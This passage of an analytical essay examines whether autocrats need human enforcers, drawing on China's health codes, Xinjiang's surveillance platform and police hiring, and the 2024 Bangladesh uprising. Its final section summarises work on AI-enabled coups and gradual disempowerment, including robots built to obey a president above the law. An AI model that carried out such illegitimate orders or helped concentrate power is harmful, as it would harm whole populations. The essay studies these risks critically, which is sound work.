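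Red codes therefore delayed the protests and made them smaller, but once a crowd had formed, the authorities turned to men who could grab people. The codes also depended on guards, ticket inspectors and shop staff to turn people away, and on police to back them up if someone pushed past. A locked turnstile could replace some of these gatekeepers, but people can climb over it.

The system also took years of pandemic rules to build. Nearly everyone had a code and expected to show it many times a day, and most people accepted this because they thought it protected them from disease. China dropped most of these checks in December 2022. A government that introduced a similar permit only to control protests would have to persuade or force far more people to use it.

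### Passports and bank accounts in India

Indian authorities threatened the farmers who marched on Delhi in February 2024 with similar penalties. The police said they would cancel the passports and visas of protesters whom cameras had linked to violence. Chandran reports that some protesters were also told that the authorities were tracking their phones and would seize their property and freeze their bank accounts to recover the cost of any damage, including to the metal barricades.

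These threats did not clear the highway, and the farmers stayed in their camps at Shambhu and Khanauri for more than a year. Some may have gone home out of fear for their savings, but nobody knows how many. The harm such a penalty does depends on what a person has, so losing a passport matters a great deal to someone with a job offer in Canada and very little to a farmer who never travels. A frozen bank account hurts almost anyone, but it also hurts relatives who depend on the money and had nothing to do with the protest.

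The cameras can also misidentify people. Chandran mentions several cases in India, mostly involving people from religious and ethnic minorities. If such errors are common in a neighbourhood, staying at home protects residents less, so they have less reason to do it.

Penalties of this kind work best as punishment after the event. They can make a protester's life miserable for months without anyone touching him, but they can't make him leave a road while he is blocking it.

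### Compliance, arrest and the people at the keyboard

Locks depend least on compliance, because a locked door holds even a prisoner who refuses every order. Ankle tags depend on compliance almost completely. Phone permits fall in between. A red code can keep someone off a train if the barrier is solid, but it does little to keep people out of a public square if they are already there or can walk to it.

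Locks, ankle tags and phone permits all depend on arrest. A prison needs an arrest before it can hold anyone, while a tag or a permit needs one only when somebody breaks the rules. Tags and permits can therefore save a great deal of labour. ICE monitors more than two and a half times as many people as it detains, and five people in Zhengzhou used phone permits to restrict 1,317. But the saving shrinks as people become less inclined to obey, and it is smallest in an uprising, when a ruler needs control most. A government that wanted to intern a large part of a population, as China did in Xinjiang, would still have to arrest those people one by one.

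The greatest change may be in how likely enforcers are to refuse an order. To block 1,317 people at stations and on roads, Zhengzhou might have needed hundreds of police officers, and any of them could have let through a pensioner who wanted her savings back. Changing the codes took three people, who altered entries in a database and did not have to face the people they were blocking. They could tell themselves that they were only inconveniencing people for a few days.

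Disobedience is also easier to spot than among police on the street, because there is a record when a clerk leaves a code green. A superior can check the list and reassign the job within minutes. With so few people involved, a ruler can choose them for loyalty and pay them well.

The same concentration gives each of them more power. A technician with access to a prison's electronic locks might be able to open every gate, whereas a guard who sides with the prisoners can open only one. Someone who runs a permit system could turn every code green on the morning of a protest, or leak the list of targets. Nothing like this is known to have happened in Zhengzhou. The three men who changed the codes were punished along with the two who gave the order, which might make the next clerk hesitate to obey. But a clerk who expects the order to come from the top would have more to fear from refusing it.

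## Surveillance and police numbers in Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in north-western China, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. From late 2016 the government interned many of them in what it called education and training centres, often for things that were not crimes under Chinese law. It also seems to have taken automated surveillance further there than anywhere else in China. Yet the regional government advertised more than 100,000 security jobs in a single year, which suggests that software could not do the work of police officers.

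The researcher Adrian Zenz estimated that camps, pre-trial detention centres and prisons held about a million people, or 10 per cent of the region's ethnic minorities. According to China Leadership Monitor, he worked from leaked police documents that put the number of detainees in 68 counties at 892,000 in spring 2018.

### How the platform picks people out

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform collects data on everyone in Xinjiang and flags people for officials to investigate. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained the phone app that officials use to communicate with the platform, and the Berlin security company Cure53 reverse engineered it. Neither had a password, so they could study the app's forms and code but not the central system.

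Some of the platform's data comes from street cameras, checkpoints that record who passes, and "wifi sniffers" that pick up the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. The platform also draws on records of electricity use and parcel deliveries. Officials type in much of the rest, including people's height, blood type and car colour.

Much of the platform seems to run on simple rules. For example, if a car's driver is not its registered owner, the platform prompts officials to investigate the driver. The app lists 36 types of people for special attention, including those who seldom use their front door, have stopped using a smartphone or collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm".

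When a rule flags someone, the platform sends an "investigative mission" to an officer's phone, with details such as the person's name, address and identity number. The officer investigates and fills in a form. For example, if someone has been abroad for too long, the officer asks the family where that person went and why, and also searches the traveller's phone if the traveller is present. Finally, the officer records whether the person seems suspicious and needs further investigation.

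This is an attempt to solve Kalyvas's identification problem for a whole population without waiting for neighbours to inform. The platform produces names in great numbers, but it has some basic gaps. On one form, the officer is asked to note whether a missing person has left Xinjiang, which suggests that the platform could not get this information from police systems elsewhere in China.

### One week in June 2017

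The China Cables, a set of secret government documents leaked in 2019, show what happened to the people the platform flagged. One of them, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), records that the platform flagged 24,412 people in four prefectures in southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017.

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
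|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Detained as criminal suspects | 706 | 2.9% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 1.7% |

The bulletin has no category for people whom officials investigated and cleared. Even if all 419 unexplained cases were people they cleared, that would be fewer than one in fifty. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020), which describes a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees, explains that the platform selects people for "possible" detention, so officials were supposed to make the decision. In this week they nearly always accepted the platform's selections. Someone may have already narrowed down the list they received, but the government seems to have needed them more to bring people in than to decide whether to detain them.

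The cases of the 5,508 people whom officials could not detain show why someone had to check in person. Some had moved away. Others had phones registered in another name or were using someone else's identity papers, and some had died but their papers were still in use. Others were hard to detain because they were public officials or university students. The committee ordered local authorities to enter households, ask questions and search for whoever was missing. It also complained of "mediocre handling" (the English translation is rather rough).

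Officials took 16,389 people into custody, counting both internees and criminal suspects. If finding each person and escorting them to a camp or cell took two officers four hours, the estimate used earlier for arrests from film, the work would have taken about 131,000 officer-hours. About 2,300 officers working eight-hour shifts every day could do that in a week. Some of the 15,683 internees may still have been waiting for transport when the committee counted them, so the work may have run into the following week.

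### Visits, phone searches and checkpoints

The work went beyond arrests. According to Human Rights Watch, Xinjiang has sent 200,000 officials from government offices, state companies and public institutions since 2014 to visit people at home and monitor them. From October 2016, officials also had to stay regularly in Muslim families' homes. They entered what they learned into the platform, which could then send out more missions. One official lamented that colleagues had worked so hard to keep up that "their eyes are so tired and reddened".

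A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Nurmuhemmet said that traffic police stopped his car and officers from a SWAT team plugged his phone into a device, using one of several cables for different models. They gave it back after five minutes. The neighbourhood office had also told residents that they could have their phones checked at the police station "for free".

Some checkpoints received real-time warnings from the platform, so officers could pick out a particular person as he arrived. The cameras and software helped officers choose whom to stop, but officers still had to question and search people and decide whether to let them go.

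Each detention could lead to others. In May 2017 police in Urumqi, the regional capital, detained an ethnic Kazakh woman and scanned her phone. According to *Preventative Policing as Community Detention in Northwest China*, they found that she had been in contact with a Uyghur woman in Kazakhstan, and she then phoned that woman to please her interrogators. The app also uses relationships as grounds for suspicion, prompting officers to investigate the relatives of people who have a new phone number or foreign links. The number of suspects can therefore grow much faster than the number of people who have done anything wrong.

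These methods gave people little chance to stay out of trouble by obeying. Nurmuhemmet said nobody knew which apps or websites the authorities had banned. Another man was questioned because he had WhatsApp on his phone. His wife sent a receipt to prove that WhatsApp had come with the phone, but the authorities soon took him to a camp. In the deterrence condition, this raises *q*, the risk to the obedient, towards *p*. People responded by avoiding anything that might be forbidden, including serious conversations with their own families. But the government did not depend on their choices. It locked up the people it distrusted, which is brute force in Schelling's terms.

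### Counting the police

Xinjiang does not publish the size of its police force, so Zenz and James Leibold, an Australian scholar of Chinese ethnic policy, collected public job advertisements. Zenz (2018) gave long excerpts from their work to a committee of the US Congress, and the two published the finished study as *Securitizing Xinjiang* (2019).

| Period | Security jobs advertised | Average per year |
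|---|---|---|
| 2006–2008 | 8,647 | 2,900 |
| 2009–2011 | 17,352 | 5,800 |
| 2012 | 12,030 | 12,030 |
| 2013 to summer 2016 | 26,476 | About 7,400 |
| Twelve months from August 2016 | 100,680 | 100,680 |

The last row covers the first year after Chen Quanguo became the region's Communist Party secretary in August 2016. About 86 per cent of the new jobs were for assistant police, who need little education and rank below regular officers. Most of them went to "convenience police stations", small posts from which police watch a fixed zone. In the centres of Urumqi and Kashgar there was one every 300 to 500 metres. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, published an estimate of 7,500 stations across Xinjiang, each with six to thirty staff. Fully staffing them would take between 45,000 and 225,000 people.

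Zenz and Leibold estimated that Xinjiang had 112,886 police by August 2017, or 4.8 per 1,000 inhabitants. That rate was more than twice their estimate for China as a whole and slightly above the rate for East Germany's regular police in 1989. The Xinjiang estimate excludes the secret police and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force.

The estimate is based on job advertisements, so it depends on several assumptions. Zenz and Leibold assumed that Xinjiang filled three-quarters of the advertised posts and lost 3 per cent of its police each year, and they had to guess the size of the force in 2007. Advertisements for assistants were also scattered across many sites and hard to count. But even if Xinjiang had filled only half the posts, it would still have had roughly 3.5 police per 1,000 people, well above the national rate.

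Xinjiang's investment in information technology rose at the same time, from 5.1 billion yuan in 2013 to 13.6 billion in 2016. By then Urumqi had more than 160,000 security cameras and 1,000 employees to watch them around the clock, or about one for every 160 cameras. The city had also divided its neighbourhoods into 6,281 "grids", which an estimated 86,000 people helped to patrol and manage, or about 14 per grid. The grids therefore took far more people than the cameras, though the two workforces are not strictly comparable because many of the people working in the grids were volunteers.

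Zenz and Leibold concluded that Chinese officials were exaggerating what digital policing could do, and that surveillance still relied in many ways on mass recruitment. Ordinary assistants watched the video, checked identity cards and scanned phones.

### Informants across China

In *The Sentinel State*, the political scientist Minxin Pei makes a similar argument about China as a whole, describing its surveillance as labour-intensive above all. The central government keeps its surveillance data secret, so he used local reports, police gazettes, leaked documents and interviews with exiled dissidents. NetGalley's summary describes a fairly small secret police that can mobilise millions of informants.

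WBUR (2024), an American radio station that interviewed Pei, put the number of informants at 16 million, more than 1 per cent of China's population. It also reported that domestic security spending rose twenty-fourfold between 1991 and 2020, although the economy also grew greatly over that period. Pei told The Diplomat (2024) that the Party can organise surveillance easily because it already has cells in companies, universities and social organisations. He says surveillance is more effective when it combines technology with labour-intensive methods.

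Informants, though, unlike police officers, don't arrest people. They only report on them, and some may report very little. Their work is easier to automate than an arrest, because a phone can reveal whom its owner meets and what he reads without anyone following him. But a neighbour can still hear what someone says in a kitchen when the phones are switched off. So although Pei's findings show that Chinese surveillance has needed a great many people, they don't show that it will always need so many.

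### Facial recognition and police hiring

The best evidence that surveillance can save police labour comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The paper compares Chinese prefectures (the administrative areas between a province and a county) quarter by quarter. It uses news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, and records from a government database of 28,023 contracts in which security agencies bought products from facial-recognition companies.

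Police bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, when the economists looked only at unrest they could predict from the weather.

It was harder to find out whether facial recognition reduced unrest, because police buy it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as though the technology causes protests. Instead, the economists tested whether weather that usually encourages unrest led to less of it in prefectures that had already bought more facial recognition. They found that one standard deviation more of the technology cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. In the basic version of the analysis, this result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, which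 makes chance harder to rule out. Facial recognition and cameras together cut the effect by at least half, while cameras alone did not reduce unrest. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security services had no clear effect either, which suggests that the police were using theirs to suppress protest.

The economists also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is consistent with cameras replacing some patrols while people are still needed to study the results.

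However, a police department can hire fewer recruits and still grow. The hiring figures may also miss most assistant police. They average 59 recruits per prefecture per year, whereas Zenz found 12,442 advertisements for assistants in three coastal provinces in nine months of 2017, or about 300 per prefecture. A department could have hired fewer regular officers and taken on cheaper assistants instead. The study also provides little evidence about Xinjiang in particular, because its main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial-level governments, which make up almost 40 per cent of Xinjiang's contracts.

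### Less work for each suspect, but more suspects

The findings from Xinjiang and from the rest of China are compatible. A police department that only wants to prevent protests can use facial recognition to find likely protesters and send out fewer patrols. In Xinjiang, the government wanted to investigate everyone and intern perhaps a tenth of the minority population. The platform made it much quicker to find each suspect, but the government pursued far more of them as a result. A different government could set the same software to flag 500 people a week instead of 24,000 and would need far fewer officers.

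Chen seems to have planned the police hiring and the surveillance together, so the platform cannot be assumed to have caused the hiring. Zenz (2023) describes how Chen spent his first nine months recruiting police and only then began the mass internments, while sending another wave of officials into the countryside as informants. Zenz and Leibold add that the police jobs were themselves a way of keeping order, because they gave well-paid work to poor and less educated people, many of them Uyghurs. Some of the 100,680 posts may therefore have had more to do with employment than with any task that machines could not do.

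By the rough estimate above, about 2,300 officers a day, or 2 per cent of the region's estimated police force, could have brought in everyone taken into custody in southern Xinjiang that week. Most of the other police work was watching, checking, patrolling and filling in forms, much of which software could plausibly take over. But the arrests may have been quick because a police station was nearby and resistance looked hopeless. With few police on the streets, each arrest could have taken ten officers rather than two.

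Guarding the detainees would have taken far more people than arresting them. At Singapore's ratio of 220 uniformed officers per 1,000 prisoners, a million detainees would need 220,000 officers, almost twice Xinjiang's estimated police force. Xinjiang surely managed with fewer, but even at a quarter of that ratio it would have needed 55,000 guards.

Zenz and Leibold's count cannot show whether Xinjiang needed fewer enforcers once it had subdued the population, because it stops in August 2017, when the internments were only a few months old. In 2019 Human Rights Watch doubted that the authorities could keep up so many investigations for long, but thought they might collect more of the data automatically. Once officials have recorded every household, they also have less to ask on the next visit. But if the government hired tens of thousands of poor young men to keep them loyal, dismissing them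 would be risky.

### Watching the enforcers

The platform also made it harder for officials to refuse quietly. The app records an officer's GPS position when he files information, scores officials' work and lets superiors see who is falling behind. Failure could be dangerous, especially for officials from ethnic minorities, because the campaign also detained officials whom the government considered disloyal.

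Many enforcers in Xinjiang came from the population they were policing, which gave them more reason to hesitate. In three recruitment drives for police assistants in Kashgar prefecture in 2015 and 2016, 83 per cent of the recruits were Uyghurs. The sample is not representative, but visitors also reported seeing many Uyghur police. The government paid these recruits well, and some joined because they thought a police job would protect them from persecution.

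Zenz cites several sources who said that minority officers could not resign freely. In February 2018, an assistant policeman from Kizilsu, in western Xinjiang, asked for help on a legal advice website. He wrote that he wanted to quit, but that his superior had threatened to send him to a re-education camp if he did.

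## The soldiers who would not fire in Bangladesh in 2024

Army officers in Bangladesh had much more freedom than the police assistants in Xinjiang, who could not safely resign. On 3 August 2024, several officers told their chief that they did not want to shoot protesters. Two days later, hundreds of thousands of people marched into the capital, Dhaka, while most soldiers stood aside. The prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled to India that afternoon after 15 years in power.

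The officers objected to shooting people, which is easier to automate than arresting them. The case therefore weakens the hope that rulers will keep depending on human enforcers because machines are bad at arrests.

### From the quota protests to the curfew

The protests began over government jobs. In June 2024 a court reinstated a rule that reserved 30 per cent of them for descendants of people who had fought for independence in 1971. Many students thought the rule favoured families with ties to Hasina's party, the Awami League.

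*Human Rights Violations and Abuses related to the Protests* (2025), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), describes how the government used increasing force against the protesters. From 14 July, party leaders incited the party's student wing to attack them. When the protesters fought back, the police intervened, and at least six people died on 16 July. One was Abu Sayed, whom police shot with metal pellets although he posed no threat. Footage of his death brought more people into the streets.

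On 18 July the wider public joined the students in trying to shut down the country. Some people in the crowds attacked police officers and public buildings. That evening the government cut off the internet and ordered the border guard, a paramilitary force commanded by army officers, to use maximum force. About 100 people died that day and nearly 300 the next. Hasina then imposed a national curfew and sent 27,000 soldiers into the streets.

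On 20 and 21 July the police and the Rapid Action Battalion (RAB), a paramilitary unit, shot their way along the highway that links Dhaka to the port of Chattogram. Army units followed to protect them from counterattack. The Supreme Court cut the quota to 5 per cent on 21 July, and the protests died down for more than a week. The security forces used the lull to make mass arrests. By early August the crowds were back, now demanding that Hasina resign.

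### Counting the dead

OHCHR estimates that as many as 1,400 people died between 15 July and 5 August. It started with 841 deaths recorded by the health ministry, compared them with lists from other sources, including civil society groups, and removed the duplicates. One intelligence agency supplied 314 names that it said were missing from the ministry's data.

The figure is an upper estimate of all protest-related deaths. OHCHR did not verify each one, and the state did not cause them all. Police reported that 44 officers were killed between 1 July and 15 August, according to UN Geneva (2025). The ministry's count is probably too low, because hospitals were overwhelmed and many families buried their dead quickly for fear of reprisals. Human Rights Watch (2026) gives a toll of over 800.

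Forensic doctors in Dhaka examined 130 of the dead. They found that military rifles had killed 66 per cent and shotguns loaded with metal pellets another 12 per cent. The security forces used both weapons, and civilians could not easily get them. If the same shares applied to all 1,400 deaths, these weapons killed almost 1,100 people.

### What the army decided

General Waker-uz-Zaman, the army chief, is related to Hasina by marriage. When he met with officers on 3 August, several complained about incidents in which soldiers had used force and said they did not want to shoot their fellow citizens. *How Sheikh Hasina fled*, a reconstruction published two years later by the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, reports that they also argued the army's weapons were too lethal to use on civilians, since one round from the guns on its armoured vehicles could kill five to seven people.

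Sources disagree about what Zaman told Hasina the next day. Two serving officers told Reuters that he and his generals decided that evening not to fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. An Indian official said Zaman then told Hasina's office that his soldiers could not carry out the lockdown. But senior officials told OHCHR that Zaman assured Hasina late that evening that Dhaka could be held. They said those at the meeting agreed that the army and border guard would block the roads into the centre with armoured vehicles while the police dealt with the crowds. In OHCHR's account, Zaman did not tell her until late the next morning that the army could not keep protesters from her residence.

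He may have changed his mind during the night, or agreed to a plan he did not intend to carry out. After Hasina's fall, army officers had a reason to say they had decided early. The army gave OHCHR no written information, so it remains unclear which happened.

The evidence is much clearer for 5 August, when the soldiers and border guards mostly let the marchers pass. One official told OHCHR that the army had not sent the forces it had promised, and another said that the border guards let through 10,000 to 15,000 people an hour. Nobody had told the police of any change, and they went on shooting even after Hasina had left. Close to 400 people died that day, more than on any other day of the protests.

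Not all soldiers refused to fire. Soldiers fired at a peaceful crowd outside Jamuna Future Park that morning and shot a man in the head. Soldiers had also fired at protesters in two parts of Dhaka on 20 July.

The army was more willing to help with arrests. In late July soldiers joined huge raids in which the police and RAB detained people, often without evidence. The police and RAB told OHCHR that they had arrested more than 11,700 people in all. As far as is known, the objections officers raised on 3 August concerned shooting and other uses of force.

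Chowdhury Abdullah Al-Mamun, then the police chief, said in his confession that he had opposed detaining the student leaders but the home minister overruled him, according to Prothom Alo's *Firing from helicopter, ‘block raid’ were political decisions*. Al-Mamun had good reason to present himself favourably, because he was testifying for the prosecution at Bangladesh's International Crimes Tribunal, a domestic court. In November 2025 it sentenced him to five years in prison and Hasina, in her absence, to death. Human Rights Watch found that the tribunal's prosecutors had relied on witness statements with nearly identical passages in several cases, so details that come only from its proceedings need some caution.

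### What the helicopters and drones did

RAB told OHCHR that its helicopters had fired 738 tear-gas shells and 747 sound and stun grenades, but no live ammunition. Witnesses said they had seen men shooting rifles or shotguns from the air. OHCHR could neither confirm nor rule out their accounts. Gas launchers can look like rifles from a distance, and some bullets that seemed to come from helicopters may have come from rooftops.

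Prothom Alo's *RAB helicopter flew with SMGs and shotguns on board* gives figures from the tribunal's investigators for 19 to 21 July. The crews took up 3,555 rounds, including 360 for submachine guns, and used 1,542. The daily figures for gas rounds and sound grenades add up to 1,542, so by these figures the crews fired no live rounds. However, the figures originally came from RAB, which had first claimed to keep no records. They also include 985 gas rounds, a third more than RAB had reported to OHCHR for the whole period. The investigators are still examining whether the crews fired live ammunition.

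The government seems to have used drones to find people. The tribunal concluded that Hasina ordered the use of drones to locate protesters and of helicopters and lethal weapons to kill them (Prothom Alo, *Sheikh Hasina ordered use of drones, helicopter, lethal weapons to kill*). A prosecutor accused a police officer, Ishtiaq Ahmed, of having his team fly drones over Dhaka and pass activists' positions to RAB and other forces (The Financial Express, 2025). Neither account describes a drone shooting at anyone.

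The army had drones capable of carrying missiles. Scramble, a Dutch aviation magazine, reported before the January 2024 election that the army had acquired six Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2s and expected six more. There is no report that it used them against the protesters. To replace the soldiers with these drones, Hasina would have had to ask the same army.

### The last two days, task by task

By 4 August the government had four main tasks in Dhaka. The last column of the table covers a hypothetical case in which the government had plenty of armed drones and ground robots, and people willing to operate them.

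| Task | What people did | What armed machines could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing the curfew | Hundreds of thousands defied it, and most soldiers did not stop them | Find people outdoors and shoot at them, but not take them home or check who had a good reason to be out |
| Blocking roads | Soldiers and border guards mostly let marchers through | Hold a road for some hours by shooting anyone who came close |
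| Firing on the march | Police shot at marchers in many places | Nearly all of it |
| Guarding the residence | Officers urged Hasina to resign, and the crowd entered after she left | Keep a crowd out for a time, but not bring supplies to the people inside |

The curfew depended on fear from the start, because the 27,000 soldiers sent out in July amounted to only one for every 6,300 of Bangladesh's roughly 170 million people. On 5 August, that fear was not enough to stop people from marching. If 300,000 people marched, and all of the nearly 400 deaths were among them, each marcher had about a one in 750 chance of being killed. A police commander had already told the home minister in July that when his men shot someone, only that person fell and "the rest do not budge".

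Machines could have made marching far more dangerous. To raise a marcher's risk of being killed to one in 20, they would have had to kill 15,000 people, but the crowd would probably have scattered long before that. Under the deterrence condition, the threat could have worked if people were much safer at home. They may not have been, since bullets had gone through the wall of a shop on 19 July and killed a woman inside.

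Almost everyone walking towards the centre of Dhaka that morning was defying the curfew, which also made a road into the city more like the junction in Ukraine than like an ordinary street. But the marchers were coming from several directions and had been advised on how to get around the blockades, so the government would have needed many robots and a lot of ammunition.

Guns around the residence might have protected Hasina from the crowd for a day or two, but she could not have governed from there for long. She also needed the armed forces' help to escape, since an air force helicopter and then a transport plane took her out of Dhaka.

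The government could therefore have attempted all four tasks by shooting people or threatening to, without taking anyone into custody that day. It would not have needed autonomous weapons either. The police and RAB were still shooting, and a few hundred remote operators from either force might have been enough for the government to do without the army.

### Would machines have saved Hasina?

More killing might have brought more people into the streets, as it had after Abu Sayed's death. But after the killings of 18 to 21 July, the protests died down, then returned in August. The curfew, the internet shutdown, the arrests and the Supreme Court's concession all came at about the same time, so it is hard to know which of them caused the lull.

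The people in charge of the machines could also have refused. Prothom Alo's *Sheikh Hasina tried to crush the uprising* reports the tribunal's chief prosecutor as saying that Hasina's security adviser suggested shooting at the crowds from helicopters on the last night. The air force chief angrily told Hasina that the adviser had already "sunk" her. If the story is true, one commander's objection may have counted for as much as the reluctance of thousands of soldiers. Hasina could have given armed drones to a more loyal commander, but she would then have depended on him.

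The army also had an interest in UN peacekeeping, to which it is the second-largest contributor. The Daily Star's *July uprising* reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said he had warned the army that taking part in the violence would lead to a ban from these missions. OHCHR was told that this prospect made officers more reluctant to order shooting. The army rejected the suggestion and said it had acted "without bias or external influence". Three retired officers told Reuters that the size of the protests and the number of deaths had made it untenable to support Hasina at all costs.

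Generals with robots would have had many of the same interests, since the UN could also ban an army for a massacre by drone, but they would have had less to fear from their own troops. M. Sakhawat Hossain, a retired brigadier, told Reuters that unease among the soldiers had probably put pressure on Zaman, "because the troops are out and they are seeing what is happening". With machines on the streets, far fewer soldiers would have seen it, and Zaman could have ignored their unease more easily.

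### Iran in January 2026

In Iran, enough of the security forces obeyed orders to suppress the protests. These began over the economy on 28 December 2025 and grew into a mass movement against the Islamic Republic, with huge rallies on 8 and 9 January. AFP (2026) reported that rights groups accused the authorities of shooting directly at protesters. *Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* (2026), a bulletin on the crackdown, records only one protest between 14 and 28 January.

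The authorities restricted communications, and estimates of the number of deaths vary enormously:

| Source of the estimate | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Iranian authorities | 3,117 |
| HRANA, a US-based rights group | 6,872 verified, with 11,280 more cases under investigation |
| Estimates in the bulletin, by mid-January | About 12,000 to 20,000 |
| Highest reports | Over 30,000 |

The New Arab reported the HRANA figures, and Salari (2026) reported the highest figures in a Euronews article, *Iran protests death toll could surpass 30,000, reports claim*. Sara Hossain, who chairs the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, said only that credible reports indicated thousands of deaths. Her mission called the crackdown the deadliest on protesters since the 1979 revolution, according to Iran International's *UN fact-finding mission urges Iran accountability for deadly crackdown*.

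Even Iran's official death toll is more than twice OHCHR's highest estimate for Bangladesh. Iran's forces obeyed orders, killed far more people and emptied the streets, which weakens the argument that more killing would have brought Hasina down anyway. It is impossible to tell how long the streets would have stayed empty, because the United States and Israel began a new wave of airstrikes on 28 February.

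The difference in obedience may be partly due to how the two states organised their forces. Iran has the Revolutionary Guards, a separate military force created to protect the regime. In Bangladesh, officers on loan from the army held the senior posts in the border guard and ran RAB's operations, so Hasina had no comparable force to use against the army.

Iran's forces also arrested more than 24,000 people by Hossain's figure, and over 50,000 by HRANA's count. Armed machines could have done much of the shooting on 8 and 9 January, but people would still have had to make those arrests. If machines had stopped the march on Dhaka, Hasina would still have needed the police to hunt down its organisers. Al-Mamun reportedly told her on the last morning that his men were exhausted and out of ammunition. Many officers had already concluded in private chat groups that shooting at civilians was no longer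 justified, but they might still have agreed to arrest civilians, as police and soldiers had done together in July.

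## Whether a regime could rule without human enforcers

Sheikh Hasina fell partly because soldiers would not shoot, so other rulers may want an army that cannot refuse. Hannah Arendt considered such an army in *On Violence* (1970). She wrote, "No government exclusively based on the means of violence has ever existed" (reproduced in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics*, 2013). Even a totalitarian ruler needed secret police and informers. Arendt thought only robot soldiers could change this, because they might let one man kill anyone he liked by pushing a button.

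A button that kills people can't arrest them, tax them or make them work, so whether a regime could rule without human enforcers depends on what it wants from the population.

### The case that machines could free rulers

Roff (2016), on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, applied a similar idea to modern autocrats. Some political scientists argue that a leader survives by rewarding a "winning coalition", the people who keep him in office, often including generals and police chiefs. Roff argued that autonomous weapons would need no such rewards, and that a ruler who linked them to systems that track people's movements and online activity could oppress the population cheaply and frighten his coalition instead of rewarding it.

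Roff answered two objections. The first was that rulers need large institutions, whose staff expect something in return. She agreed that this had been true of every regime so far, but pointed out that all of them had relied on people to do the terrorising. The second was that people eventually rise up against constant terror. Roff thought they might or might not, and that a ruler with foreign aid or natural resources could survive. Her first answer is the weaker one, because a ruler who no longer has to pay soldiers still has to pay tax officials and engineers, unless machines replace them too.

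Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, assume that future AI will outperform the best human experts and control robots that can replace soldiers completely. They don't expect such systems to obey one person by default. In one of their scenarios, a president insists that military robots follow his orders during a dangerous rivalry with another country. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the president but never settle which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots will obey him even when his orders are illegal.

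A plotter would not need to control the whole army. Davidson and colleagues note that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana and 60 deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. These cases are good evidence that a few armed people can seize a government, but weak evidence that a few can run one. Ghana's new rulers took over a country that already had police, clerks and tax collectors. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes AI workers doing those jobs too, replacing anyone who goes on strike, and eventually replacing even the ruler's closest allies.

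*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how a similar result could come about without a coup. States have depended on their citizens for taxes, labour and military service, which has pushed many states to educate people and give them political rights. A government might automate this work one task at a time, to save money or keep up with rival states. Elections could continue while the government had less and less reason to care about voters. Citizens would also lose revolution as a last resort, since machines might detect and stop unrest before it put pressure on the government.

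In *War by Other Means*, Severini (2026) agrees that citizens would lose leverage but argues that the firms that build the machines would gain it. He calls draft-dodging, desertion and mutiny "solved problems when robots predominate". But a company can withdraw its services or raise its price. Google left Project Maven, an American military AI programme, in 2018 after its employees protested, and Elon Musk denied Ukraine the use of his Starlink satellite network in waters off Crimea. During the recent war with Iran, SpaceX and the Pentagon haggled over the subscription for controlling drones, and the cost of each drone doubled.

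A state could nationalise such a firm, but Severini thinks this would destroy what made it valuable, because the best engineers would leave and innovation would slow. These losses would be a serious problem for a country fighting an advanced enemy, but they matter less to an autocrat who wants to control unarmed citizens, since older drones would be enough and he can stop engineers from leaving the country. The firm keeps leverage over him mainly if the machines need its servers, spare parts or regular software updates.

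### Replies from the sceptics

Lian (2026) offers the most direct reply in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, arguing that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance but that "seeing is not enforcing". In Lian's account, autocrats still rely on people to do the coercing, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. This fits the record in Xinjiang, where a platform that flagged thousands of people a week needed officers to go and find them. The argument is less convincing about armed machines, which can do some of the enforcing themselves. Lian also writes about today's regimes, whereas *AI-Enabled Coups* is about machines that do not yet exist, so both could be right.

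Another problem, which Lian and Jason Anastasopoulos raise in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, is that any system that predicts who will cause trouble makes mistakes. A regime that flags people readily punishes many who are harmless and provokes a backlash, while one that flags fewer misses real opponents. They call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that better engineering won't remove it, because real threats are rare, people adapt to surveillance, and officials manipulate the figures. In the University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, Anastasopoulos says the errors "create real political problems" for regimes that rely on these systems.

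Suppose a country of 10 million people has 1,000 serious organisers. If the system's sensitive setting flags 90 per cent of them and 1 per cent of everybody else, it catches 900 organisers and about 100,000 harmless people. If a stricter setting flags 60 per cent of the organisers and 0.1 per cent of everybody else, it catches 600 organisers and about 10,000 harmless people. To catch the extra 300 organisers, the regime would have to punish about 90,000 more harmless people.

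The sensitive setting would still deter people. An organiser's risk of punishment is 90 per cent and anyone else's is 1 per cent, so by the deterrence condition people have a strong reason not to organise, even though more than 99 per cent of those flagged are harmless. But the regime would have to decide what to do with the 100,000 people flagged. Holding them would take a great many guards. Killing them would take few people, but almost everyone in the country might then know of a harmless person who had been killed. A better system would flag fewer harmless people, which could make the dilemma much milder but never quite remove it.

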